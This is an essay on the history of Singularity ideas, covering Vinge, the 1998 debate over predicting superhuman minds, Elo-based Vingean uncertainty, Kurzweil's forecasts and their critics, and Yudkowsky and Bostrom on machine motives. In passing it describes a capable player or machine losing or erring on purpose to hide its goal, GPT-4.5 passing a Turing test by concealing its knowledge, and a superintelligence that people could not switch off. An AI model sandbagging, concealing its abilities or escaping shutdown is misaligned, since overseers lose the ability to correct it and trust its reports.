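In 1998 Vinge thought the clearest sign of a coming Singularity would be programmers giving up specifying every step and turning to methods more like biology. If that happened, he thought, animal terms might be the best way to describe the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years. This was a good guess. From about 2012, neural networks took over much of AI research. Engineers train these systems instead of writing out their rules, and then have to find out by experiment what they can do.

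Vinge had less success predicting the route to the Singularity. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, ranked four possibilities as if he were betting on them. He put an abrupt takeoff from vast numbers of small networked devices first. No Singularity at all came second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its networks. He did not include a research project to build an AI, which was the first route in his own essay. He called such betting "really foolish", but in 2010 he still thought the approach to the Singularity should be easier to predict than what comes after it.

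### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could exceed a human one. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind, though he found it hard to say precisely what that would be like. His example of the weak form thinks a million times as fast as the people around it, so one second for them is eleven and a half days for the machine, and a week is about 19,000 years. Vinge doubted that people could keep such a mind confined.

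To explain the limits of speed, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times the normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably still know no algebra. The example illustrates well that speed alone cannot supply an ability that a mind lacks altogether. It does not settle whether people lack any such ability, a question that occupied much of the 1998 debate.

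People could understand a weakly superhuman mind at least in outline, as a person with a great deal of time. Computer copies of human brains would fall into this category. Vinge noted that running them faster would not make their minds any greater, although outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity. He thought many speculations about superintelligence rested on this weak model, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong one.

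Vinge's sketch of strong superhumanity is mainly about the boundaries of a mind. Such beings could communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. Without fixed boundaries, it is hard to imagine what one would do in their place. In a 1996 essay, Vinge compared them with bacteria, which exchange genetic material so freely that even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions, and with corporations, which merge and split without losing their knowledge.

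But these features concern how a mind is organised more than how able it is. Two dull minds could merge into something strange but not clever, and a brilliant mind could have boundaries as firm as any person's. In Hall's terms, Vinge's picture combines being hyperhuman with being allohuman. A machine might be only one of these, and each makes prediction difficult in a different way.

Nick Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence*, in the chapter covered by the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter qualitatively, like Vinge's strong form. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together so well that the whole far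 outperforms any existing mind or group across many fields. Neither of Vinge's terms clearly covers this third form, although his network route and Hall's copied experts both lead to it.

Damien Sullivan, a participant in the 1998 debate, argued that collective superintelligences already exist. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, but a company can build one. An audience member at a 1982 conference had told Vinge much the same thing, that this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. People predict companies fairly well, usually by assuming that they will try to make money. This is mildly encouraging, but companies consist of people who can explain themselves to other people. A quality superintelligence might have no part that thinks at a human level.

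### The opaque wall

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now led quite soon to something they could not know. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* grew out of Hanson's invitation to 34 people, including Good, to comment on this and the rest of Vinge's idea. Thirteen people commented, though Good did not, and Vinge replied. A public email discussion followed for two weeks. People Vinge had talked to earlier mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind, but this group objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

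Bostrom complained that the word "singularity" combined three claims. Verticality means that technical progress becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means that minds greater than human ones are created. Unpredictability means that beyond some date people can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three. If the first two came true but the third did not, Bostrom asked, would there have been no Singularity, or would Vinge have been wrong about its nature?

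Separating the claims is useful because they need different evidence. The objections to a fast explosion count against Verticality but not against the other two. Bostrom was not sure that Unpredictability would hold, even if the other two did. It is a very strong claim because it means that nobody can know about the later world, not merely that nobody does yet. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events, because they could not tell which actions would help. That is discouraging, but it does not show that the claim is false. Bostrom also thought people could predict some things. He suggested that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economic reasoning would describe some of their behaviour. These are reasonable conjectures, but the first depends on the machine's goals, which are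 the hardest part to know.

Robin Hanson disputed the comparison behind Vinge's limit on human foresight, that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson replied that minds are not ranked in levels, each unable to understand the one above. In theories of language and computation, there is a sharp distinction between general systems, which can express a wide range of ideas, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Human beings can think abstractly, and they already know a good deal about minds in general. Groups of people also understand things that no member understands alone. Hanson therefore expected human foresight to fade gradually rather than end at a definite point.

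In the public discussion, the programmer Hal Finney argued that even insects manage some prediction. He judged an insect's model of the world by whether it serves the insect's purposes. Butterflies flee large animals, which helps them escape people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived among people. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. The argument is fair up to a point, but a simple model may succeed for a long time and then fail when the stronger party does something new. A cockroach's instincts help it escape a descending shoe but not poisoned bait, because nothing in its history prepared it for such bait.

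Sullivan's other argument, in *PHIL*, an earlier message to the same mailing list, was bolder than Hanson's. He compared minds with computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can do much more than one with 4 kilobytes, but they differ only in degree, whereas both differ in kind from a wristwatch. Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can imitate any other computer, given enough memory and time. Sullivan thought people were universal in this sense, at least when they use paper and other aids. He concluded that a broad-minded person, given time and data, could understand anything a superior mind could do. He added that he might never know if he was wrong.

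Hall made a similar claim about human learning, and both may be right in principle. But the condition about time matters a great deal for prediction. A person would need about 2,700 years to work step by step through one day's thinking by a mind a million times faster, and by then the prediction would be useless. A person could also carry out every step without understanding the whole, just as a clerk could follow a chess program's calculations by hand and still have no idea why it gave up its queen. Sullivan's argument gives people some hope of understanding a superhuman mind's work afterwards, especially if the machine helps explain it, but much less hope of predicting that work.

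Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Predicting means judging some futures to be more probable than others, and one way to start is to rule some out.

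Nielsen argued that people can discover what future technology will be unable to do without knowing what that technology is. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever do it. In 1982 two groups used elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states.

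Computer science also supplies limits, but some are firmer than others. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Theorists have proved that no ordinary deterministic program can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, but the standard proof does not cover them. Other limits were only conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case, and many researchers built on it until AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anyone who had listed it as a permanent limit on superhuman minds would have been wrong. Even a proved limit may matter less than it seems, because a machine that fails on the worst cases of a problem can still solve all the cases that anyone cares about.

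Some limits apply to every possible predictor. Scientific American describes work by the computer scientist David Wolpert, who set out to prove that any universe, whatever its laws, contains facts that no mind inside it can learn by experiment or predict by computation. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have found a further limit, undecidability, in physical systems that include some swirling fluids. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny uncertainties grow until the forecast is worthless, but a predictor with infinitely detailed knowledge could avoid this problem. Even that predictor could not always predict what an undecidable system will do. A superhuman mind would therefore also be unable to fully foresee the future. But people can infer rather little from this about what such a mind would do with the abilities it has.

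Vinge conceded more in his replies than his reputation suggests. He had once proposed that after the Singularity people could attain any goal that they could state and objectively measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument". He was prepared to defend a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still intuitively favoured the stronger version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

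He even described a superhuman mind that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Its self-awareness would be no deeper than a person's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would do a vast amount of unconscious work. He observed that awareness is probably a small part of the human mind too. People could talk with such a being and follow its conclusions. But if it explained its decisions only as well as people explain their hunches, people would still have trouble predicting its next decision.

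Hanson found it hard to object to the milder wording and argued about timing instead. Most people would accept that their descendants in a billion years may be difficult to picture, but Vinge expected something similar within decades. In 2010 Vinge said that no one knew more than before about the world after the Singularity. He had also begun to prefer a different comparison, with the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. On that view, people may have to predict many kinds of mind, and knowledge of one might not apply to the others.

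### Unsure of the moves, surer of the result

Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed a precise idea contained in Vinge's difficulty. A person who could always predict a chess program's moves could play as well as the program by making those moves, so anyone who plays worse than the program cannot always predict them. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns this into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

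The proof covers only perfect prediction by people using their own abilities. Engineers with a second copy of a program could often predict its moves exactly by running the copy first. This would not make them better chess players, although they and the copy together would play as well as the original. Yampolskiy also accepts that people may predict better than chance, as when a beginner can tell that a master will recapture after their queen is taken.

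An observer can know a great deal about the outcome of a game without knowing the moves. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better chess than its programmers and made moves they could not foresee, but they still knew it would try to win. Arbital calls this state Vingean uncertainty, in which observers become less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead.

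This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a random process, as an imaginary program called RandomBlue shows. Suppose a spectator has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will make, and so gives each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those same probabilities. On any single turn, the spectator has the same expectations about both programs' moves, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. If there are always 20 legal moves, the chance that RandomBlue will reproduce one particular sequence of 40 moves is about 1 in 10^52.

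An opponent should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two programs. If RandomBlue makes a move that seemed unlikely because it looked bad, the opponent can relax, since the move probably is bad. The same move from Deep Blue should worry the opponent. Deep Blue rated it above the alternatives it searched, so the move probably has a strength that the opponent missed. Someone who treats a superhuman player's surprising moves as noise will consistently be too optimistic about their chances.

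Chess ratings put numbers on confidence about the result. In the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player who leads an opponent by d rating points has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points makes the power of ten equal to one tenth, so E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. The last column below gives the uncertainty about the winner in bits, assuming no game ends in a draw. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

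| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

A club player rated 2000 who watches a friend of equal strength play a world champion rated 2800 may have little idea what the champion will do next. If 20 moves seem equally likely, the uncertainty about the next move is 4.3 bits. But the uncertainty about who will win the game is only 0.08 bits. If the friend's opponent were rated 2200 instead, the club player would probably predict individual moves better but would be much less sure of the result.

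The Elo formula forecasts results using only the results of earlier games, so a person who doesn't know the rules of chess could use it just as well. That is an advantage when the player is too strong for anyone to follow, but a new machine that has played nobody has no rating. A rating also covers only one activity, and success in one kind of work may be a poor guide to success in another. OpenAI's research agents, for example, were much better at monitoring training runs than at some kinds of programming.

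### When the result is uncertain too

In noughts and crosses, best play always leads to a draw, and anyone can learn it. No machine can therefore play the game at a superhuman level, and people can narrow the sensible moves down to a few. Arbital notes that unpredictability may break down when a task is very simple and isolated from the rest of the world. Superior ability also stops helping where luck or physical law decides the outcome. We should not expect even the most capable machine to beat a fair roulette wheel or send a signal faster than light. When two equally strong superhuman machines have opposing goals, people cannot predict the moves or the winner.

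The problem is more serious when people do not know the machine's goal. The Elo formula assumes that both players are trying to win. A champion who wants a child to enjoy the game may lose on purpose, so the rating gap would not predict the result. Turing's machine did something similar when it made deliberate arithmetic mistakes to pass for a man. In each case, greater skill makes the player better at achieving its actual goal, and an observer who assumes a different goal will confidently predict the wrong result.

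The rules of chess define winning, but few activities outside games have such rules. Yampolskiy points out that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Even if they are confident that a very capable machine will succeed, they know almost nothing about the result, because so many different worlds could fit that description. His proof rules out perfect prediction of the system's steps even when the observer fully knows its final goal, so an observer who must also guess the goal is in a worse position than a spectator at a chess match.

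Knowing a system's goal precisely lets people predict only one feature of the outcome. That is enough in chess, where checkmate leaves the rest of the world unchanged. Suppose a city asks a superhuman planner to halve the time people spend in traffic. The city can be fairly sure the planner will succeed, but it might do so by improving signals, moving jobs out of the centre or making driving so expensive that poorer people stay at home. Yampolskiy observes that any desired state can be reached in endless ways, most of them undesirable, usually because of side effects. People who care about those effects therefore need to know something about how the goal will be reached.

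Arbital suggests that observers can sometimes infer a machine's goal from the results it has already brought about. If its past actions all led to one kind of result, observers can reasonably expect a similar result even when they can't predict its next action. This works well for a chess program, which pursues the same aim in every game. It is less reliable for a machine that has just acquired new abilities, because its record dates from before it could do the things people now want to predict.

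## Kurzweil's Singularity and the merging of people with machines

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil also expects machines to exceed people by the middle of the twenty-first century, but in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecasts that people will merge with their machines and become superhuman themselves. He defines the Singularity as a future period when technical change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

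People tend to assume they will keep a place beside the machines they build, and Kurzweil has defended this assumption in more detail than almost anyone. His defence holds only if progress is smooth enough for people to keep up, and if they can merge with the machines while the machines still depend on them.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from the claim that evolution, in which he includes technology, speeds up because each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he explains why one technology can reach its limits without stopping the general trend. Progress with any single method follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. As the curve flattens, people turn to another method and progress continues.

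Kurzweil's main example is the amount of calculation that $1,000 buys. It rose through five computing technologies, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines and found that the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

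He explains this with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to W. Computers help people add to that knowledge, so W grows in proportion to itself. This is ordinary exponential growth, the case of k = 1 in the growth model used earlier for Good's argument. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially:

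dW/dt = c·N·W

Whenever N doubles, the percentage growth rate of W doubles too. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. It becomes extremely steep but, unlike the curve for k = 2, stays finite at every date.

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He estimates that the general rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure counts each decade at its closing rate, with ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, because there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress.

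### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil compares computers with brains by taking a part of the brain that researchers understand fairly well, estimating the computing needed to reproduce what it does, and scaling up. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. An estimate based on hearing also gives about 10^14, and one based on a simulated piece of the cerebellum gives 10^15. Kurzweil rounds up to 10^16 calculations a second to be cautious.

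The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three assume that the rest of the brain needs as much computing per gram or per neuron as the part somebody has modelled. If planning or language needs far more, all three are too low. Kurzweil replies that even large errors matter little, since an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, and one a billion times too low by about 21. But those figures depend on computing power growing as fast as he predicts. If the amount of computing available for $1,000 doubles only every two years, the same errors would mean delays of 20 and 60 years.

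Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020. The software would come from reverse engineering the brain, which meant working out its principles of operation and copying them. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer that passes the Turing test by the end of that decade.

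Kurzweil gets the date of 2045 by extrapolating further. He assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy a billion machines at $1,000 each. He estimates the capacity of all human brains at 10^26 calculations a second, or 10^16 for each of ten billion people.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
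| New capacity bought each year, at a trillion dollars | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| New machines compared with all brains | equal | a billion times greater |

The last column contains the famous claim that the intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. That claim depends on the top row, where the figure rises a billionfold between 2032 and 2045. This takes about 30 doublings, or one every five months. Elsewhere in the book Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 of computing will match a thousand brains by 2030, which is 10^19 calculations a second, but even from there the figure would have to double every eight months. So the date does not follow from the yearly doubling that he observed. If that rate continued from 2032, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second in 2062.

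AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, also questions the threshold in its reconstruction of the argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil thinks the early 2030s will not be the Singularity, because machines that merely equal humanity do not expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why equality should fall short while a factor of a billion qualifies. The billionfold threshold might make sense as an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should certainly have happened. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil argues for fast progress in software without comparing it to the pace of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

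### Past the human level without a break

Kurzweil's curve of computing power continues past the human level without a break. In his 2001 essay, he projects that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023, that one cent will buy it in 2037, and that $1,000 will buy the power of the whole human race in 2049. He expects machines to cross the human level when they pass the Turing test, about 16 years before the Singularity.

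Kurzweil expects a machine that reaches this level to go past it, because it will keep the advantages computers already have, such as being able to copy what they learn to one another. A person who has learned French or read *War and Peace* can't pass on that knowledge in the same way. Kurzweil and his colleagues spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and anyone else's computer could then download the result in seconds.

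Kurzweil insists that from a mathematical point of view there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". The change will look like a break to people who remain as they are, but he expects most people to change too. He predicts neural implants first, and later billions of nanobots, robots no larger than blood cells, that enter the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. This lets him keep picturing machines as becoming more like people even after they exceed the human level. Machines first acquire human abilities, and then people acquire the machines' abilities, until the two can no longer be told apart.

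In one illustration, Kurzweil writes that when scientists are a million times more intelligent and work a million times faster, an hour will bring a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so speed alone accounts for the whole century and the extra intelligence adds nothing. Kurzweil predicts what Vinge calls strong superhumanity, but his calculation includes only the weak kind, which is faster thinking.

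Kurzweil quotes Good and Vinge and accepts that machines will improve their own designs, but he and Vinge mean different things by "Singularity."

| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The arrival of superhuman intelligence | Exponential growth in information technology, including AI |
| Pace | Quite possibly abrupt, perhaps under 100 hours | Very steep, but continuous over decades |
| Predictability | Difficult or impossible to see beyond | Difficult, but people can say meaningful things about it |
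| Who becomes superhuman | Machines, networks or amplified people | People, by merging with machines |
| Do human values carry over? | Uncertain, since an amplified person may no longer be the same person | Largely, because the machines grow out of human civilisation |

Kurzweil and Vinge attribute the Singularity to different causes, so different evidence would support or weaken their claims. A long slowdown in computing would be a serious problem for Kurzweil's argument, whereas a single superhuman program would be enough to support Vinge's, even if it ran on expensive hardware.

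Kurzweil, like Vinge, uses the image of a horizon to describe the limits of prediction, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion. In the *Epilogue* to his book, he points out that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without going inside one. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because physicists can rely on laws that hold there as well as here. Physical laws, like the limits Nielsen pointed to, are no guide to what a future civilisation will want.

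Kurzweil's reasons for expecting human values to survive are mostly historical. He expects the new intelligence to derive from human design, share a civilisation with people, and have great respect for its biological heritage. He acknowledges that the Singularity will also make people better able to act on their destructive inclinations. A shared history is some reason to expect shared values, but not a strong one, since people have often used what they inherited for purposes their ancestors would have hated.

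### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's timetable in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level AI also needs software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument in terms of three ways to get that software. Researchers could understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045.

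Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step gets harder. Better scanners do not remove this difficulty. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* cites their example of a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected to Kurzweil's book that data about the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only steadily.

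Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not addressed the book's arguments. His more substantial reply is that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The science writer Matt Ridley, who finds this reply persuasive, reports that it depends on the genome supplying only about 25 million bytes of information for building a brain. Much of the brain's apparent complexity would then be repetition, as in the cerebellum, where one basic wiring pattern recurs billions of times.

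*Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) had already rejected this way of measuring complexity. A genome starts a process of development, and later events keep adding information. The number of transistors in an Intel processor likewise doesn't limit the complexity of the operating systems and games that run on it. Kurzweil could answer that a machine may also learn from its surroundings, so its designers only need to supply the starting point. That seems right, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand, just as the rules of chess fit on a page but nobody can work out how to play well just by reading them.

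The dispute turned out to matter less than either side expected. The language models of the 2020s, neural networks trained on text, came from something like the third route, with little help from brain scans or theories of how people think. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience but wrong that its difficulty would hold up AI. Kurzweil came closer to predicting this in his 2001 essay, which suggested training neural networks to understand language and then letting computers read all the world's literature. But he called copying the brain the most compelling scenario and built his timetable around it.

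### Curves through chosen milestones

The law of accelerating returns also depends on charts of history. In one, Kurzweil plots major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, from a gap of two billion years between the first life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the Web.

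A list can produce such a line just because people remember recent events better. Suppose a historian picks one important event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from ten. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and they form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian in 1500 could have drawn the same chart, with the line running down to that year.

Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had chosen events to suit his theory. He combined 15 lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got the same trend with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters and got a similar line. This answers the charge well, but it doesn't solve the problem of memory, because modern authors compiled all the lists and would tend to include more events from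 recent times. Modis did not accept Kurzweil's conclusion. He argued that real growth processes follow S-shaped curves and level off.

The charts of particular technologies rest on firmer measurements, and the dispute over them is about which technologies Kurzweil chose. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of cherry-picking because he omits the many technologies that have violated the law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil can fairly reply that his fastest trends concern information technologies, but this makes the law less useful for predicting medicine or nanobots, where progress also depends on slow trials and difficult chemistry.

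Kurzweil also writes that technology is approaching the "knee of the curve", where growth suddenly becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no such point. Its apparent knee depends on the scale of the vertical axis, so people at any date can draw a chart that places them just before it.

### What the person would add

Kurzweil says that biological intelligence stays effectively fixed while the machine intelligence in people's brains at least doubles every year. If he is right, and the two parts of a merged mind begin equal, the biological part supplies less than a thousandth of the whole after ten years and less than a billionth after thirty. Kurzweil accepts this, and writes that the nonbiological portion will ultimately predominate.

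In Kurzweil's account, machines master everything the brain does, including pattern recognition and emotional intelligence, so the small biological part of a merged mind would have no job that only it could do. The brain is also slow. He estimates that signals travel at least three million times as fast in electronics as in nerves. At that ratio, a merged mind that waits one second for its biological part loses the equivalent of 35 days. A rival that never consulted a brain would have a large advantage, and so would a merged person who stopped consulting the biological part.

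Kurzweil argues that the combination of people and machines will still be human. He defines humanity by its urge to extend its reach beyond its current limits, and he calls himself a "patternist" because he regards a person as a continuing pattern of information. He argues that the particles in a body change within weeks but the pattern persists. On this view, a person who moves gradually into a machine survives, even if the original brain ends up contributing almost nothing.

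That may be a good account of survival, but it changes the claim about people's place. The claim is now that some superhuman machines used to be people, rather than that people are useful to such machines. Anyone who accepts patternism and merges in time may be content with this, but someone who thinks the brain itself matters will see it as a slow replacement.

The brain might still keep one job, deciding what the merged mind is for. It would be like a shareholder in a company whose business is far too complicated for the shareholder to follow. The shareholder has authority but has to rely on what the managers choose to report. And a person who contributes only goals is hardly different from an unmerged person with an obedient machine.

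Kurzweil writes that superhuman intelligences will seem to be devoted servants to people who decline to merge with machines, but that satisfying these people's wishes will take only a trivial portion of the machines' intellectual power. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, Molly, a woman from 2004, worries that her machine assistant will keep her happy and in the dark. George, a machine from 2048, replies that she will be able to grasp what he is doing if she really wants to, though it turns out that she would first have to become enhanced.

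### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024), still places human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of such forecasts, quotes his prediction that AI will by 2029 "do everything that any human being can do", which is a much larger claim than that it will pass a conversation test.

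Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have a mixed record. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations a second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected about $1,000 to buy that speed by around 2020, but Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, is still slower. It can do at most 1.8 × 10^15 calculations a second with very rough four-bit numbers, and about 5.6 × 10^13 at the precision scientists more often use.

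The growth rate matters more than the missed date. A personal computer did a little over 10^9 calculations a second in 2005, so the computing power that about $1,000 buys has since doubled about every 12 months on the generous count and every 15 months on the stricter one. This growth is impressive and close to the rate Kurzweil saw in 2005, but his 2045 date requires the doublings to become more frequent, and they have not. At this pace, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second in about 2060 on the generous count and 2077 on the stricter one. Spending ten times as much as he assumed would bring his threshold forward by only three or four years.

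The Turing test forecast has done better. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test in 2025, four years before Kurzweil's deadline. But he had said that passing would indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a person's, and this result did not, because GPT-4.5 passed by giving answers that concealed much of its knowledge.

Kurzweil also has a bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who wagered in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*, and they are much stricter than those of the 2025 tests. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings must also place it at least as high as two of the three people. The 2025 tests were short and used untrained interrogators, so they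 do not settle the bet, but they make Kurzweil's side look much stronger than it did in 2002.

Brain science has moved more slowly than Kurzweil hoped. According to Computerwoche, he forecast that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025, and they could not. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with Kurzweil's estimate of a hundred billion for a human brain.

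Brain-computer interfaces have improved a great deal, but their progress also shows how extrapolation can go wrong. In 2002 people could send a computer about 2 bits a minute by brain signals alone, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed woman with implanted electrodes had communicated at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The system got roughly a quarter of the words wrong when it used a large vocabulary. Counting five letters as a word, that is a 62-fold gain in 17 years, or a doubling about every three years. If the speed had kept doubling every 11 months, as it did between 2002 and 2006, the woman would have communicated at about 340,000 words a minute.

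These implants help people with paralysis type, speak or move a cursor. They send a person's intentions to a machine but do not add memory or reasoning to the brain. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that nanobots able to scan the brain from inside would be viable by 2030, but no such nanobots existed in 2026.

Whether advanced AI or the means of merging with it arrives first may matter more than the date of either. Wood (2011), in *Future technology*, imagined someone who has looked forward for decades to merging gradually with computers, only for a new kind of AI to arrive suddenly, much sooner than expected. By 2026 AI was well ahead, with systems that could write programs and prove theorems, while the fastest links from a brain to a computer were still slower than talking.

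## Bostrom, Yudkowsky and whether a superhuman mind would have human motives

If superhuman machines arrive before people can merge with them, much depends on the machines' motives. A machine can have a motive without having feelings, as long as it chooses its actions because they lead to a particular result. People usually take motives for granted because everyone they have dealt with gets hungry, likes some company and wants to stay alive. In December 1998, on a mailing list for futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom disagreed about what would motivate a mind far above the human level.

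Yudkowsky (1998), who was 19, thought that superintelligences would work out what is truly good and then do it. In a message two days earlier, he had assumed that nobody, including himself, knew what objective morality requires, and he wanted to leave the question to minds better able to answer it. He argued that the machines would spare people without instructions if morality required it, and that forcing them to would be immoral if it did not.

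Bostrom replied that a machine might know what is good and not care. Some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some level of intelligence. Bostrom (1998) therefore proposed that people define a moral system that places great value on human survival, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to follow it. Commenting on Vinge the same year, he wrote that any tendency of clever beings to rebel in favour of a worthier goal is at most a law of human psychology, which need not apply to a machine. A superintelligence's only goal could be to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a mistake.

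His argument does not depend on whether morality is objective, and a few days later Bostrom wrote that he was not claiming it is. Even if there are moral truths, a machine could learn them without adopting any of them, as a historian learns the customs of a vanished people.

Yudkowsky said that building values into the machine was exactly the wrong answer. If designers defined "human" too rigidly, for instance, the machine would keep people alive for billions of years but forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom thought safeguards could reduce this risk, such as a clause letting people and their descendants overrule the machine by democratic decision. Yudkowsky admitted that it would be a real problem if superintelligences did not follow morality, but he saw no way to find out except by trying. This is a poor method because nobody could switch off a superintelligence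 afterwards.

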